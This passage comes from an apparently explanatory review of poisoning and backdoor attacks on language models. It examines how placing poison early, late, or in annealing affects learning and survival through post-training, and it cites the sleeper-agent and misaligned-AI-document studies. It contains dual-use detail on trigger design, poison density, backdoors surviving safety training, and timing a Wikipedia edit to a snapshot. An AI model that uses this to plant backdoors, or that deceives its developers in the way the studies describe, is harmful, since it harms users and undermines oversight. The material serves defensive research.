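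Bergsma and colleagues also use the curves to explain a result from Llama 3. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model improved strongly when the developers trained it on exam-style mathematics in the annealing phase, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. For the larger model, the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three training steps. By this account, the model could retain almost nothing from those tokens, and poisoned documents making up 1% of them would probably have had little effect either. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain the model to check their explanation.

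*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the most direct test of the trade-off. It reports more than 250 runs that kept the total amount of training and the amount of curated data fixed, and varied only the timing of the curated data and the learning rate schedule. The main model had 630 million parameters and was first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It was then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics, with no example repeated.

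With the 10% budget, the model could train only on mathematics for the last tenth of this stage, or on an even mix of mathematics and web text for the last fifth. Mixing in the mathematics earlier led to a lower final error on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but saving all of it for the end was best when the rate stayed constant. The reversal also appeared in a three-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

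The toy model gives the same ranking. In a linear decay to zero, the learning rate averages 5% of its peak over the last tenth of training and 10% over the last fifth. Spreading the mathematics over the last fifth instead of the last tenth therefore doubles the average learning rate at which the model trains on it. At a constant learning rate, placing it earlier brings no such gain and leaves more time for forgetting.

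*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* links this result to work on data curricula (deliberate orderings of the training text) by Luo and colleagues, who had also found that low learning rates late in training make poor use of the best data.

A mathematical analysis of a simplified model supports the experiments. Saving all the curated data for the end is optimal at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate decays linearly and strongly enough and the curated share is small enough. If the rate falls almost to zero, any curated share below about 63% is small enough. Under further assumptions and with long enough training, the best plan starts with web text alone, gradually mixes in the curated data, and ends with curated data alone.

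Unlike the toy model, this analysis includes the random noise in each update. Developers need a final decay to reduce that noise, even if it makes the last documents count less. In all 19 comparisons of decay length, error on curated data was lowest when the learning rate stayed high as that data first appeared, then fell only over the last 10% to 40% of the period when the data was in use. Starting the decay together with the curated data helped the 630-million-parameter model compared with a constant rate, but hurt the mixture-of-experts model in the main experiments.

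A smaller comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* supports the same conclusion. The report tested a higher share of curated data over the last 10% of training with two learning rate schedules. The extra curated data helped with warmup-stable-decay, where the decay began at the same point as the data change, and this combination had the best average score, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, the model trained on extra curated data did slightly worse than the one trained on the ordinary mixture.

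The developers suggest that the model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for this. In their earlier schedule comparison, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak. On such a cosine curve, it would already be down to about 12% of the peak when the last tenth of training began. Mo and colleagues likewise warn that too steep a decay can stop learning early. But the differences in score were small, and the developers still planned further experiments to test their explanation.

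If developers adopt the learning rate schedules that make the best use of curated data, the model would also train on any poisoned document in that data at a higher learning rate. Late poison may therefore be more effective under these schedules than under one that decays throughout. This is an inference from experiments with billions of useful tokens, and a few hundred poisoned documents might behave differently.

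### Why contributions may not add up

Chang and colleagues found that a model's first exposure to a passage raised the probability of the correct words more than the average later exposure did. Exact repeats produced a larger immediate gain than new wordings, but the model also forgot them faster, so the results were similar after 2,000 steps. Early exposures can therefore change how much later ones add, so the toy model is only approximate when it counts them separately.

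Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor needs a minimum number of exposures. If so, a moderate change in the effect of each exposure could matter a great deal near that threshold and hardly at all far above it. The threshold might also depend on the learning rate during the exposures.

The experiments with invented facts suggest that later training can weaken a backdoor even though its trigger rarely appears in clean text. Training on unrelated web text made the model forget much of what it had learned about the invented governments. A behaviour that the model has learned firmly may last longer than a fact it has seen once or ten times, but only experiments with actual poison can measure the difference.

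## Experiments on poisons placed early, late and throughout training

Souly and colleagues report the most direct tests of timing in the appendices of their paper on the 250-document result. They planted backdoors at different points in pretraining, and in fine-tuning they varied the order of the examples and the learning rate. None of these runs switched to a curated mixture or repeated a favoured source, so they tested some features of an annealing phase separately but not a complete annealing phase.

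### Poisoned batches at three points in pretraining

Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Souly and colleagues took its checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, when the model had processed about 73 billion, 149 billion and 298 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint on ten batches in which every sequence contained poison. Each sequence had the trigger at a random point, followed by 300 tokens of German.

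Pythia's learning rate fell during training, so the three checkpoints would normally learn at different speeds. To isolate the effect of the earlier clean text, the team trained all three at the low rate used at step 142,000. In tests with three random seeds, each checkpoint reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences. A model near the end of pretraining therefore learned the backdoor about as easily as one that had processed a quarter as much text.

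The team then repeated the test at each checkpoint's original learning rate. The number of batches needed was roughly the same, but the results from step 35,000, where the rate was highest, were noisier.

Souly and colleagues say only that the learning rate at step 142,000 was the lowest of the schedule. It was clearly above zero, since a model learns nothing at a rate of zero. If Pythia followed a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak, a common choice, the rates at the three checkpoints would be about 87%, 55% and 10% of the peak. In that case, a nearly ninefold change in learning rate would have made little difference to the number of poisoned batches needed. The test could easily miss smaller effects, however, because each batch added 1,024 poisoned sequences at once.

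The 4,096-sequence figure is also a poor estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs late in training. It is about 16 times the 250 documents that worked in the main experiments, but these batches were as densely poisoned as possible, and the team had already found that denser batches require more poisoned samples. The similarity between the checkpoints is therefore more informative than the number.

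These tests also measured ASR as the model went through the poisoned batches, before any further clean training. They show how quickly the model learned the backdoor at each point, but not how much of a backdoor from step 35,000 would remain after the 108,000 steps that followed in the original run.

### Clean training after the poison

To test how long a backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, as Chang and colleagues found when models forgot invented facts. The backdoor still sometimes worked at the end of the run, although only five of the model's 143,000 batches had contained poison. Accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

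Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a phrase similar to the trigger, but this error largely disappeared early in the clean training. Souly and colleagues note that this gives attackers a reason to place poison earlier, because a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to detect. Late poison has less time to fade but may leave a less precise backdoor.

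In another test, the team started from the checkpoint at step 71,000 and planted the backdoor with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches. Once ASR was close to 100% in each case, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly in all three models, but at different speeds. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. ASR at the end of poisoning therefore does not predict on its own how long a backdoor will last. The team did not try to derive a rule from three cases.

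All these periods of clean training are short compared with a modern run. In OLMo 2's training, the average exposure came about 476,000 steps before the end in the main stage and about 6,000 steps before it in the late phase. If ASR kept falling with the logarithm of the number of steps, it would fall almost twice as much between 6,000 and 476,000 steps as between 100 and 1,000. But this extrapolates to hundreds of thousands of steps from a curve measured over fewer than 1,000. The Pythia test also used the lowest learning rate in the schedule, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that models forget more slowly at low rates.

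*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, describes a backdoor that lasted through a much longer run. The developers added harmless poison to trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Triggers of three Latin words made the model switch from English to French or German. The attack had a high success rate even though the model saw each poisoned sample only once. This suggests that a simple backdoor can survive dilution at modern scale when the poison is spread throughout the training data. The experiment did not compare stages of training, so it does not show whether the early samples contributed much.

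### Poison at the start and end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the data was harmless instructions. The team either shuffled all the data or moved the poisoned examples and refusals to the start or the end. They ran each setting five times, with one pass through the data per run.

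The table gives the results for a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and for one that decreased linearly from the same value.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | About as effective as at a constant rate |
| All at the start | Conflicting descriptions | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective from about 100 examples, ineffective with 20 | Ineffective |

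Under a constant learning rate, poisoned examples placed at the end worked well when there were enough of them, as one would expect if the model had no time to forget them. Twenty examples failed at the end, which surprised the team because they report that 20 were enough at the start. They infer that clean fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely remove one the model had already learned. As further support, they found that the attack needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when the whole dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

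However, Souly and colleagues describe early poison inconsistently. They write in the appendix text that 20 examples are sufficient at the start, but in a figure caption for the same experiments they call early poison mostly ineffective. They do not state outright when they measured ASR in these runs, but their argument that clean training did not completely remove the backdoor makes sense only if they measured it at the end of fine-tuning. In that case, "sufficient" might mean that the backdoor still worked sometimes, and "mostly ineffective" that it usually failed, but this is a guess.

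In a longer test with all the poison placed first, ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. At a batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps, although a caption gives 32,000. Pythia's backdoors faded more slowly over similar numbers of steps, but the two experiments differ in the model, the behaviour, the learning rate and the kind of clean data.

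The claim that clean training before poisoning makes a backdoor harder to learn also seems to conflict with the Pythia result, where the amount of earlier training made no visible difference. Both could be true, because the Pythia test had 1,024 poisoned sequences in every batch and could not have detected a change from 20 to 100 in the number of poisoned examples needed. The Llama model was also learning a new task during its clean fine-tuning, while Pythia was continuing with the same kind of text.

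### How many more examples a lower learning rate requires

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model at several constant learning rates, lower rates required more poisoned examples. They measured this effect more precisely by training GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using datasets of 1,000 examples with the poisoned ones spread evenly. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers set a multiplier on its learning rate. The attack success rate passed 80% with 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16, but required 90 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 1.

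A sixteenfold cut in the learning rate therefore raised the number of examples by a factor of only 4.5. If the relationship is a power law, the number needed grows as

*N* ∝ η^(−0.54)

where η is the learning rate. The team increased the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten, so the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. The toy model of timing makes each document's effect proportional to the learning rate, which would have required 320 examples instead of 90. It may therefore exaggerate how much a low learning rate protects a model.

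The evidence is too limited to treat this exponent as a general law. It comes from two ends of a single set of experiments, and OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning method. In the Pythia test, the learning rate hardly changed the number of poisoned batches.

### What carries over to an annealing phase

"Late" in the Llama experiment means the very last examples, so the failure of late poison under a falling learning rate does not settle the question for annealing phases, even though they also end with a low rate. With 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals at the end of a 10,000-example run, the poison falls in the last 2% of training. If the learning rate drops to zero, its average over that stretch is 1% of the starting value. By the power law above, an attacker would then need about 13 times as many examples as at the starting rate.

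Developers usually mix a favoured source evenly through the late phase, so its documents arrive at every learning rate in the decay. The better comparison is therefore the Llama run with evenly spread poison and a falling learning rate, where the attack worked about as well as at a constant rate. If an exposure's effect is proportional to η^0.54, where η is the learning rate, evenly spread exposures in a linear decay to zero have on average 65% of the effect of exposures at the starting rate. An attack that needs 250 exposures at the starting rate would then need about 385 during the decay. Under the toy model's assumption that the effect is proportional to the learning rate itself, and ignoring forgetting, it would need 500.

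These figures suggest that the learning-rate decay itself is a modest obstacle for an attacker. They don't account for the advantage the attacker gains from having less training afterwards. They also use the learning rate at the start of the decay as the baseline, and in some recipes that rate is already well below the peak. OLMo 2's late phase, for example, began at about a fifth of the peak.

The Pythia tests suggest that a model can still learn a backdoor at low learning rates. If Pythia's lowest learning rate was a tenth of its peak, it was the same fraction of peak as OLMo 2's rate halfway through its late phase. The tests don't show what happens at rates closer to zero.

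Applying the fine-tuning results to pretraining is riskier. One poisoned example makes up about 3% of a fine-tuning batch of 32, while a typical poisoned document would fill 0.04% of a batch in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning data is also much narrower than a late mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and instructions, some of which might interfere with the backdoor or reinforce it. Together, the experiments suggest that a model could learn a simple backdoor during an annealing phase, but they do not show whether this would take fewer poisoned documents than in the main stage.

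### Misaligned documents in a real mid-training stage

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a language model behave badly. The study does not involve a backdoor, but it compares a main stage with a realistic mid-training stage. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then reset the learning rate and trained on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data that included longer documents, a higher-quality web mixture and multiple-choice questions.

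The team wrote synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the harmful option, such as deceiving its developers. They added these documents throughout both stages, only in mid-training, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. They then tested the models on scenario questions, each with two possible actions, and measured how often the models chose the misaligned one. Some questions came from the scenarios used to write the documents, and the others had no matching documents. The table shows the results before post-training.

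| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Throughout both stages | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Extra stage after mid-training | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Documents placed only in mid-training had a much larger effect than documents spread through both stages, even though they had one-eleventh as many tokens. The three placements ranked in the same order when the team used documents about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced misaligned choices on the matching questions from 44.7% to 9.2% when spread throughout, 6.0% when placed in mid-training and 0.9% when placed in the extra stage.

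This is the strongest evidence so far that text added late in training can have an outsized effect. But we can't use it to estimate how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. Half a billion tokens is about 680,000 documents of average length, compared with 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The documents also changed how the model behaved on a whole class of ordinary questions, without a trigger, and the success of such attacks may depend on the documents' share of the training data. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition because of the cost.

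The two late stages used the same set of synthetic documents, but at different densities. The documents made up about 1% of the mid-training data and half of the data in the extra stage, where the other half was text from mid-training. Their larger effect in the extra stage could therefore come from their higher density, their later position or both.

The model that had seen misaligned documents from the start unexpectedly became substantially less misaligned over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the share of such documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. If backdoors behaved similarly, the effects of exposure in the main stage and the late phase would not simply add up, and an attacker might gain less than expected from a source that appears in both.

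Most models came close to their final rate of misaligned choices early in mid-training, so the team suspects much less data would have been enough. They did not test smaller amounts, though such tests would be more relevant to an attacker with few documents.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have placed a backdoor's poisoned documents only in a mid-training or annealing phase. Hu and colleagues raised the question in October 2026, but they placed their poisoned documents at random positions in a single pretraining stage.

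A fair test of timing has to keep the number of exposures fixed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) introduced safety data at different points in a 600-billion-token run, such as at the start or after 20% of the tokens, so models that got the data earlier also trained on more of it. That design suits a developer deciding when to start using safety data, but it cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

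Wei and colleagues' *Hubble* experiments on memorisation provide a better design to follow, because they put the same texts into different quarters of training. Their insertion method would also suit a poisoning experiment, because it kept the clean text and its order almost the same in every run. Wei and colleagues placed each text between two existing documents in a training sequence and never split it across sequences.

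Researchers could apply this approach to an open recipe such as OLMo 2's, which has a late phase of 50 billion tokens. Every group in the table would use the same poisoned documents, each appearing once, spread evenly over 50 billion tokens.

| Group | Position of the poison | Data in the late phase | Learning rate in the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison before the phase | Last 50 billion tokens of the main stage | Curated | Falls to zero |
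| Poison in the phase | Late phase | Curated | Falls to zero |
| Ordinary data | Late phase | Ordinary pretraining mixture | Falls to zero |
| Constant rate | Late phase | Curated | Stays at its starting value |

Comparing poison placed before the annealing phase with poison placed during it, at equal density, would measure the effect of timing. The group trained on ordinary data would show how much of that effect comes from the curated mixture, and the group trained at a constant learning rate would show how much comes from the learning rate decay.

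A single number of documents would not be enough. If 250 poisoned documents gave an ASR near 100% in every group, the experiment could miss a large difference in how many the attacker needs. Researchers would have to try several numbers, such as 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 500, and find where each group passes a fixed ASR, say 50%. The advantage of late placement would then be

*A* = *N*(before) ÷ *N*(in the phase)

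where *N* is the number of poisoned documents needed in each group. A value of 1 would mean that the phase makes no difference, and a value of 4 that an attacker needs a quarter as many documents in it.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish and language-switching backdoors would both suit the test. Researchers would need to measure ASR just after the last poisoned document and again at the end of the run, and test similar-looking triggers both times. This would separate how well the model learns the backdoor from how well it retains it. Each setting would also need several random seeds, since Hu and colleagues' results varied widely between seeds.

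Testing four groups with six document counts and three seeds would take 72 runs. The runs with poison in the late phase could all start from the same clean checkpoint and would need 50 billion tokens each. The runs with poison before the phase would need 100 billion each. The total is about 4.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than the main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Using a 1-billion-parameter model instead would take about a seventh of the compute.

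This design would not test poison from much earlier in the main stage, which the model has far longer to forget. To test that, researchers would have to train models from scratch with poison spread across the whole main stage, probably at a smaller scale. They could use models the size of the smaller *Hubble* ones and add a late phase with a curated mixture.

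## Whether the poison survives post-training

Developers usually deploy a model only after post-training, so a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it still works then. Most of the results so far, including the 250-document result and the Pythia tests of timing, are attack success rates (ASR) measured before any post-training. Those rates can overstate or understate the risk in the deployed model. Fine-tuning on clean examples may erase a backdoor that worked perfectly in the base model. It may also bring out one that hardly showed, because a base model has not yet learned to hold a conversation or use a tool.

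Post-training matters most for poison placed late in pretraining. A model that trains on a poisoned document halfway through the main stage may forget it during the rest of pretraining, but if the document comes in the annealing phase, little training besides post-training remains before release. Late placement therefore helps an attacker little if post-training reliably removes backdoors, but may help a lot if they mostly survive it.

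### What lasted in the first experiments

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on open collections of helpful conversations and safe answers, then used the same data for preference training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, to varying degrees. The gibberish backdoor still worked on nearly every prompt. The backdoor that makes a model repeat private prompts leaked more text than a handwritten attack did on clean models, except in the smallest model, where it leaked slightly less. The attack without a trigger still shifted the models' comparisons of products and facts towards the attacker's choice, on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

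The harmful-compliance backdoor failed to produce a consistent rise in unsafe answers, as measured by a safety classifier. But poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared, while clean models did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The failure could therefore reflect successful safety training, a poorly learned backdoor or both.

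The experiments also can't show how much of each backdoor was removed by post-training. The poison imitated conversations, which base models handle badly, so the team measured most of the attacks only after fine-tuning.

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained less than half as many poisoned tokens as the smallest amount that clearly survived post-training here. The researchers did not post-train the models in those runs, so their 250-document result tested only base models.

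Hubinger and colleagues had earlier reached a more worrying conclusion about safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoor, especially in larger models. Zhang and colleagues object that this method uses large amounts of malicious data, and doubt that a real attacker could insert data between pretraining and safety training. An attacker who poisoned a source used in an annealing phase could insert data at roughly that point, although far less of it. The sleeper-agent result may therefore be more relevant to late poison than to poison scattered through a web crawl.

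### Training directly against the behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested whether their language-switching backdoor survives post-training. They treated German output as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and built a "simulated alignment" dataset of 2,000 German questions with English answers. The poisoned Pythia models had never learned to follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned some of them on up to 52,000 general instructions. They then trained the models on the alignment examples for 250 steps. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the instruction training.

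More of the backdoor survived in GPT-3.5-turbo, where the team had planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. About 50 to 100 alignment examples weakened it considerably, and with at least 100 the attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero. Souly and colleagues think the service probably changes only a small number of weights, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove than one from pretraining.

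The Pythia models had learned the backdoor in a short burst of heavily poisoned batches, so they are probably the closest existing test of what post-training does to concentrated poison. The result seems unfavourable to an attacker who relies on late placement, but every alignment example trained the model away from the exact behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer can do that for behaviour it already knows to be undesirable, such as harmful compliance, but it would have to guess that an attacker had chosen a behaviour like responding in German.

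Post-training does not always remove the behaviours its examples oppose. Safety examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and the harmful-compliance backdoor disappeared. But the ordinary answers in Zhang and colleagues' data were coherent text, which opposes gibberish just as clearly, and the gibberish backdoor survived. How firmly a model learned the behaviour before post-training probably matters too.

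### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through a fuller post-training process that included reinforcement learning. In the main runs, they trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning went through about 144,000 examples five times. Most of these were an even mix of terminal commands and general instructions, and about a tenth were safe answers. Preference training then used about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

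The team tested each finished agent on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. An attempt succeeded if the agent's output contained the attacker's command. The main measure counts a prompt as a success if any of its attempts succeeded. The team argues that this suits a deployed agent because it may encounter the trigger many times. The single-attempt measure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The table gives averages over three random seeds after all three stages of post-training.

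| Model size | Trigger | Any of 32 attempts | Range across seeds | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Natural file path | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Natural file path | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Natural file path | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
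| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The largest agent produced the attacker's command on about half of all single attempts with the natural trigger, so that result does not depend on the generous measure. With the rare string, the choice of measure makes a large difference. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

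1 − (1 − *p*)³²

For *p* = 1.8%, this gives about 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of prompts that worked repeatedly, while most never worked. An attacker could not count on reaching a given user by trying again.

The difference between the triggers may be partly an effect of the test prompts. Prompts with the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up, and the attacker's command is a plausible answer to such a request. For the rare string, the team used unrelated shell tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. In the controls, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts at ordinary shell tasks without a trigger, and clean agents never produced it. But the controls did not include setup requests without the file path, so some of the 92.7% could come from the type of request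 rather than the path.

The next table follows the model with 4 billion parameters from stage to stage.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path, any of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Natural path, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
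| Rare string, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor far more visible. According to Hu and colleagues, a base model has not yet learned the test's conversation format, so it seldom produces the command even if it has learned the association. With the natural trigger, ASR across the three seeds ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining but exceeded 80% in every run after fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor.

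Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little. Both were short, at roughly 220 steps and 60 batches of tasks respectively, so longer training might have more effect. The poison also did not lower scores on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned base models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

The attack success rates in both tables are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, which described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. When the poison imitated conversations instead, as Zhang and colleagues' had, the largest agent's final ASR was 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a pattern of responses but do not correct what the model has learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly.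 If it is right, a persistence result for one kind of document may not apply to another, even when the behaviour and number of documents are the same.

The effect was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. The team used the rare string and trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
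| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, and the 0.07% is about 22 attempts out of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so some trace of the backdoor probably survived. These results don't support a stronger conclusion, because the lowest rate did better than one twenty times higher, which the team attributes to noise, and the 0.1% run in this comparison was the best of the three seeds in the main experiment.

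Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because average ASR rose with model size in the main experiments. That is possible, and with the natural trigger all three runs of the largest model had a higher ASR than every run of the smaller ones. With the rare string, however, the ranges of the two larger models overlap, and in the single runs with 50,000 documents the largest model had a lower ASR than the middle one.

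### How much training follows a late poison

We can estimate from the published settings how much training separates a late document from release. In the toy model of forgetting, this depends on the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. Hu and colleagues pretrained for about 122,000 steps, with the learning rate falling along a cosine curve from 0.001 to 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 steps with a peak rate of 0.00004, and the other two stages add very little to the sum.

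| Part of training | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|
| Second half of pretraining | 11.6 |
| Last tenth of pretraining | 0.22 |
| All of post-training | 0.23 |

Post-training adds only about 2% to the training that follows a document at the midpoint of pretraining, but it at least doubles the training that follows a document in the last tenth. Even so, the total including post-training is at most 0.45 for the late document, compared with 11.8 for the one at the midpoint. By this measure, a backdoor from late in pretraining should fade much less before the model reaches users, provided that the model learned it at the low learning rates of that period.

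However, the measure ignores what the later examples contain, which can matter far more. The simulated alignment of Pythia removed a backdoor in 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so its learning rates sum to at most 0.0025. That is about a hundredth of the sum for Hu and colleagues' post-training, which left their backdoor in place. The comparison is loose because the Pythia team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Still, a short stage aimed at the right behaviour seems to remove a backdoor more effectively than a long one aimed at something else.

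### Documents about AI behaviour, before and after post-training

No published experiment has followed a backdoor from a mid-training or annealing phase through post-training, and Hu and colleagues leave the effect of such a phase as an open question. The closest evidence is about documents that contain no trigger and change a model's general behaviour.

Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data at different stages, then post-trained the models using a process based on Olmo 3's. They trained the models on two passes over 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. About 7% of the conversations and 10% of the pairs dealt with safety.

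Documents about well-behaved AI systems had a lasting effect. The team tested the finished models with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A model that had trained on such documents throughout chose the misaligned action in 9% of the matching scenarios, compared with 34% for a model that had not.

But late placement lost its advantage after post-training. When the documents came in an extra stage at the very end, misaligned choices rose from 0.9% in the base model to 15.2% after post-training. When the documents were spread throughout, the rate rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. The late documents still achieved nearly the same final result with one-eleventh of the tokens. That may not be an effect of timing, because the team did not test whether the smaller amount would have worked as well when spread throughout.

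Documents about misbehaving AI systems, which are closer to poison, gave a different result. A model trained on them throughout was less misaligned after post-training than one that had never seen them. Tice and colleagues report that when the documents came late, misalignment increased and the increase lasted through post-training. Drawing on other research, they suggest that seeing undesirable behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model that first sees it near the end of training might not get that benefit.

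Good behaviour faded faster when the documents that produced it came late in training, but bad behaviour lasted only when its documents came late. An attacker would care more about the second result, but both are tentative because each condition had a single training run and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mainly with misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the model. More closely targeted safety training might have removed the bad behaviour that late documents produced.

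### Removing and adding text in the annealing phase

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of removing text from training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, and removed documents related to dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. One model had a strict filter in both stages. Another had the same strict filter in the main stage and a more selective one in the annealing phase, which removed 5.0% of the annealing documents instead of the strict filter's 9.4%.

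The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the targeted biology, and that knowledge was hard to restore even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about it. No model was filtered only in the annealing phase, so the results do not show how much that phase contributed. Because the team also left out ordinary instruction tuning, their evidence on persistence covers later fine-tuning by other people but not the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

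In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false information and added them to the annealing phase, expecting this to suppress the unwanted knowledge further. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of that knowledge, although the models seemed slightly slower to relearn it under attack.

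They offer two explanations. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Each document was also a separate rewrite with its own errors, so the documents did not give one consistent false account. Poisoned documents for a backdoor all contain the same association, so they might not have this weakness. The experiment shows that text in an annealing phase can fail to have the effect its writers wanted, even when they control the training run.

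The same study is a reason for caution about backdoors that seem to have disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The two did about equally well on standard tests, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking and left the filtered models unchanged. If post-training sometimes suppresses a backdoor in a similarly shallow way, a customer who later fine-tunes the model on unrelated data might bring it back. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested for that.

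Checking whether late poison survives post-training would add little compute to an annealing experiment. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, pretraining took about 1,730 GPU-hours and all of post-training about 100. Researchers could therefore post-train every poisoned model and compare early and late placement again afterward. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking of the two could change.

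## Who can place text in the favoured sources

A source's extra weight helps an attacker only if the attacker can get text into it. Volunteers remove bad edits from Wikipedia, and developers filter the code and papers they collect, while many ordinary web pages accept comments from strangers. A comparison of sources therefore needs the chance of getting in as well as the weight:

expected exposures per attempt = *p* × *e*

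Here *p* is the probability that an attempt to place a text gets it into the training data, and *e* is the source epochs, as before. An attacker gains nothing by choosing a source that developers use four times as often if each attempt is a quarter as likely to succeed.

### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape its live site, so developers train on snapshots, the copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia regularly publishes. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is online when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after they revert it.

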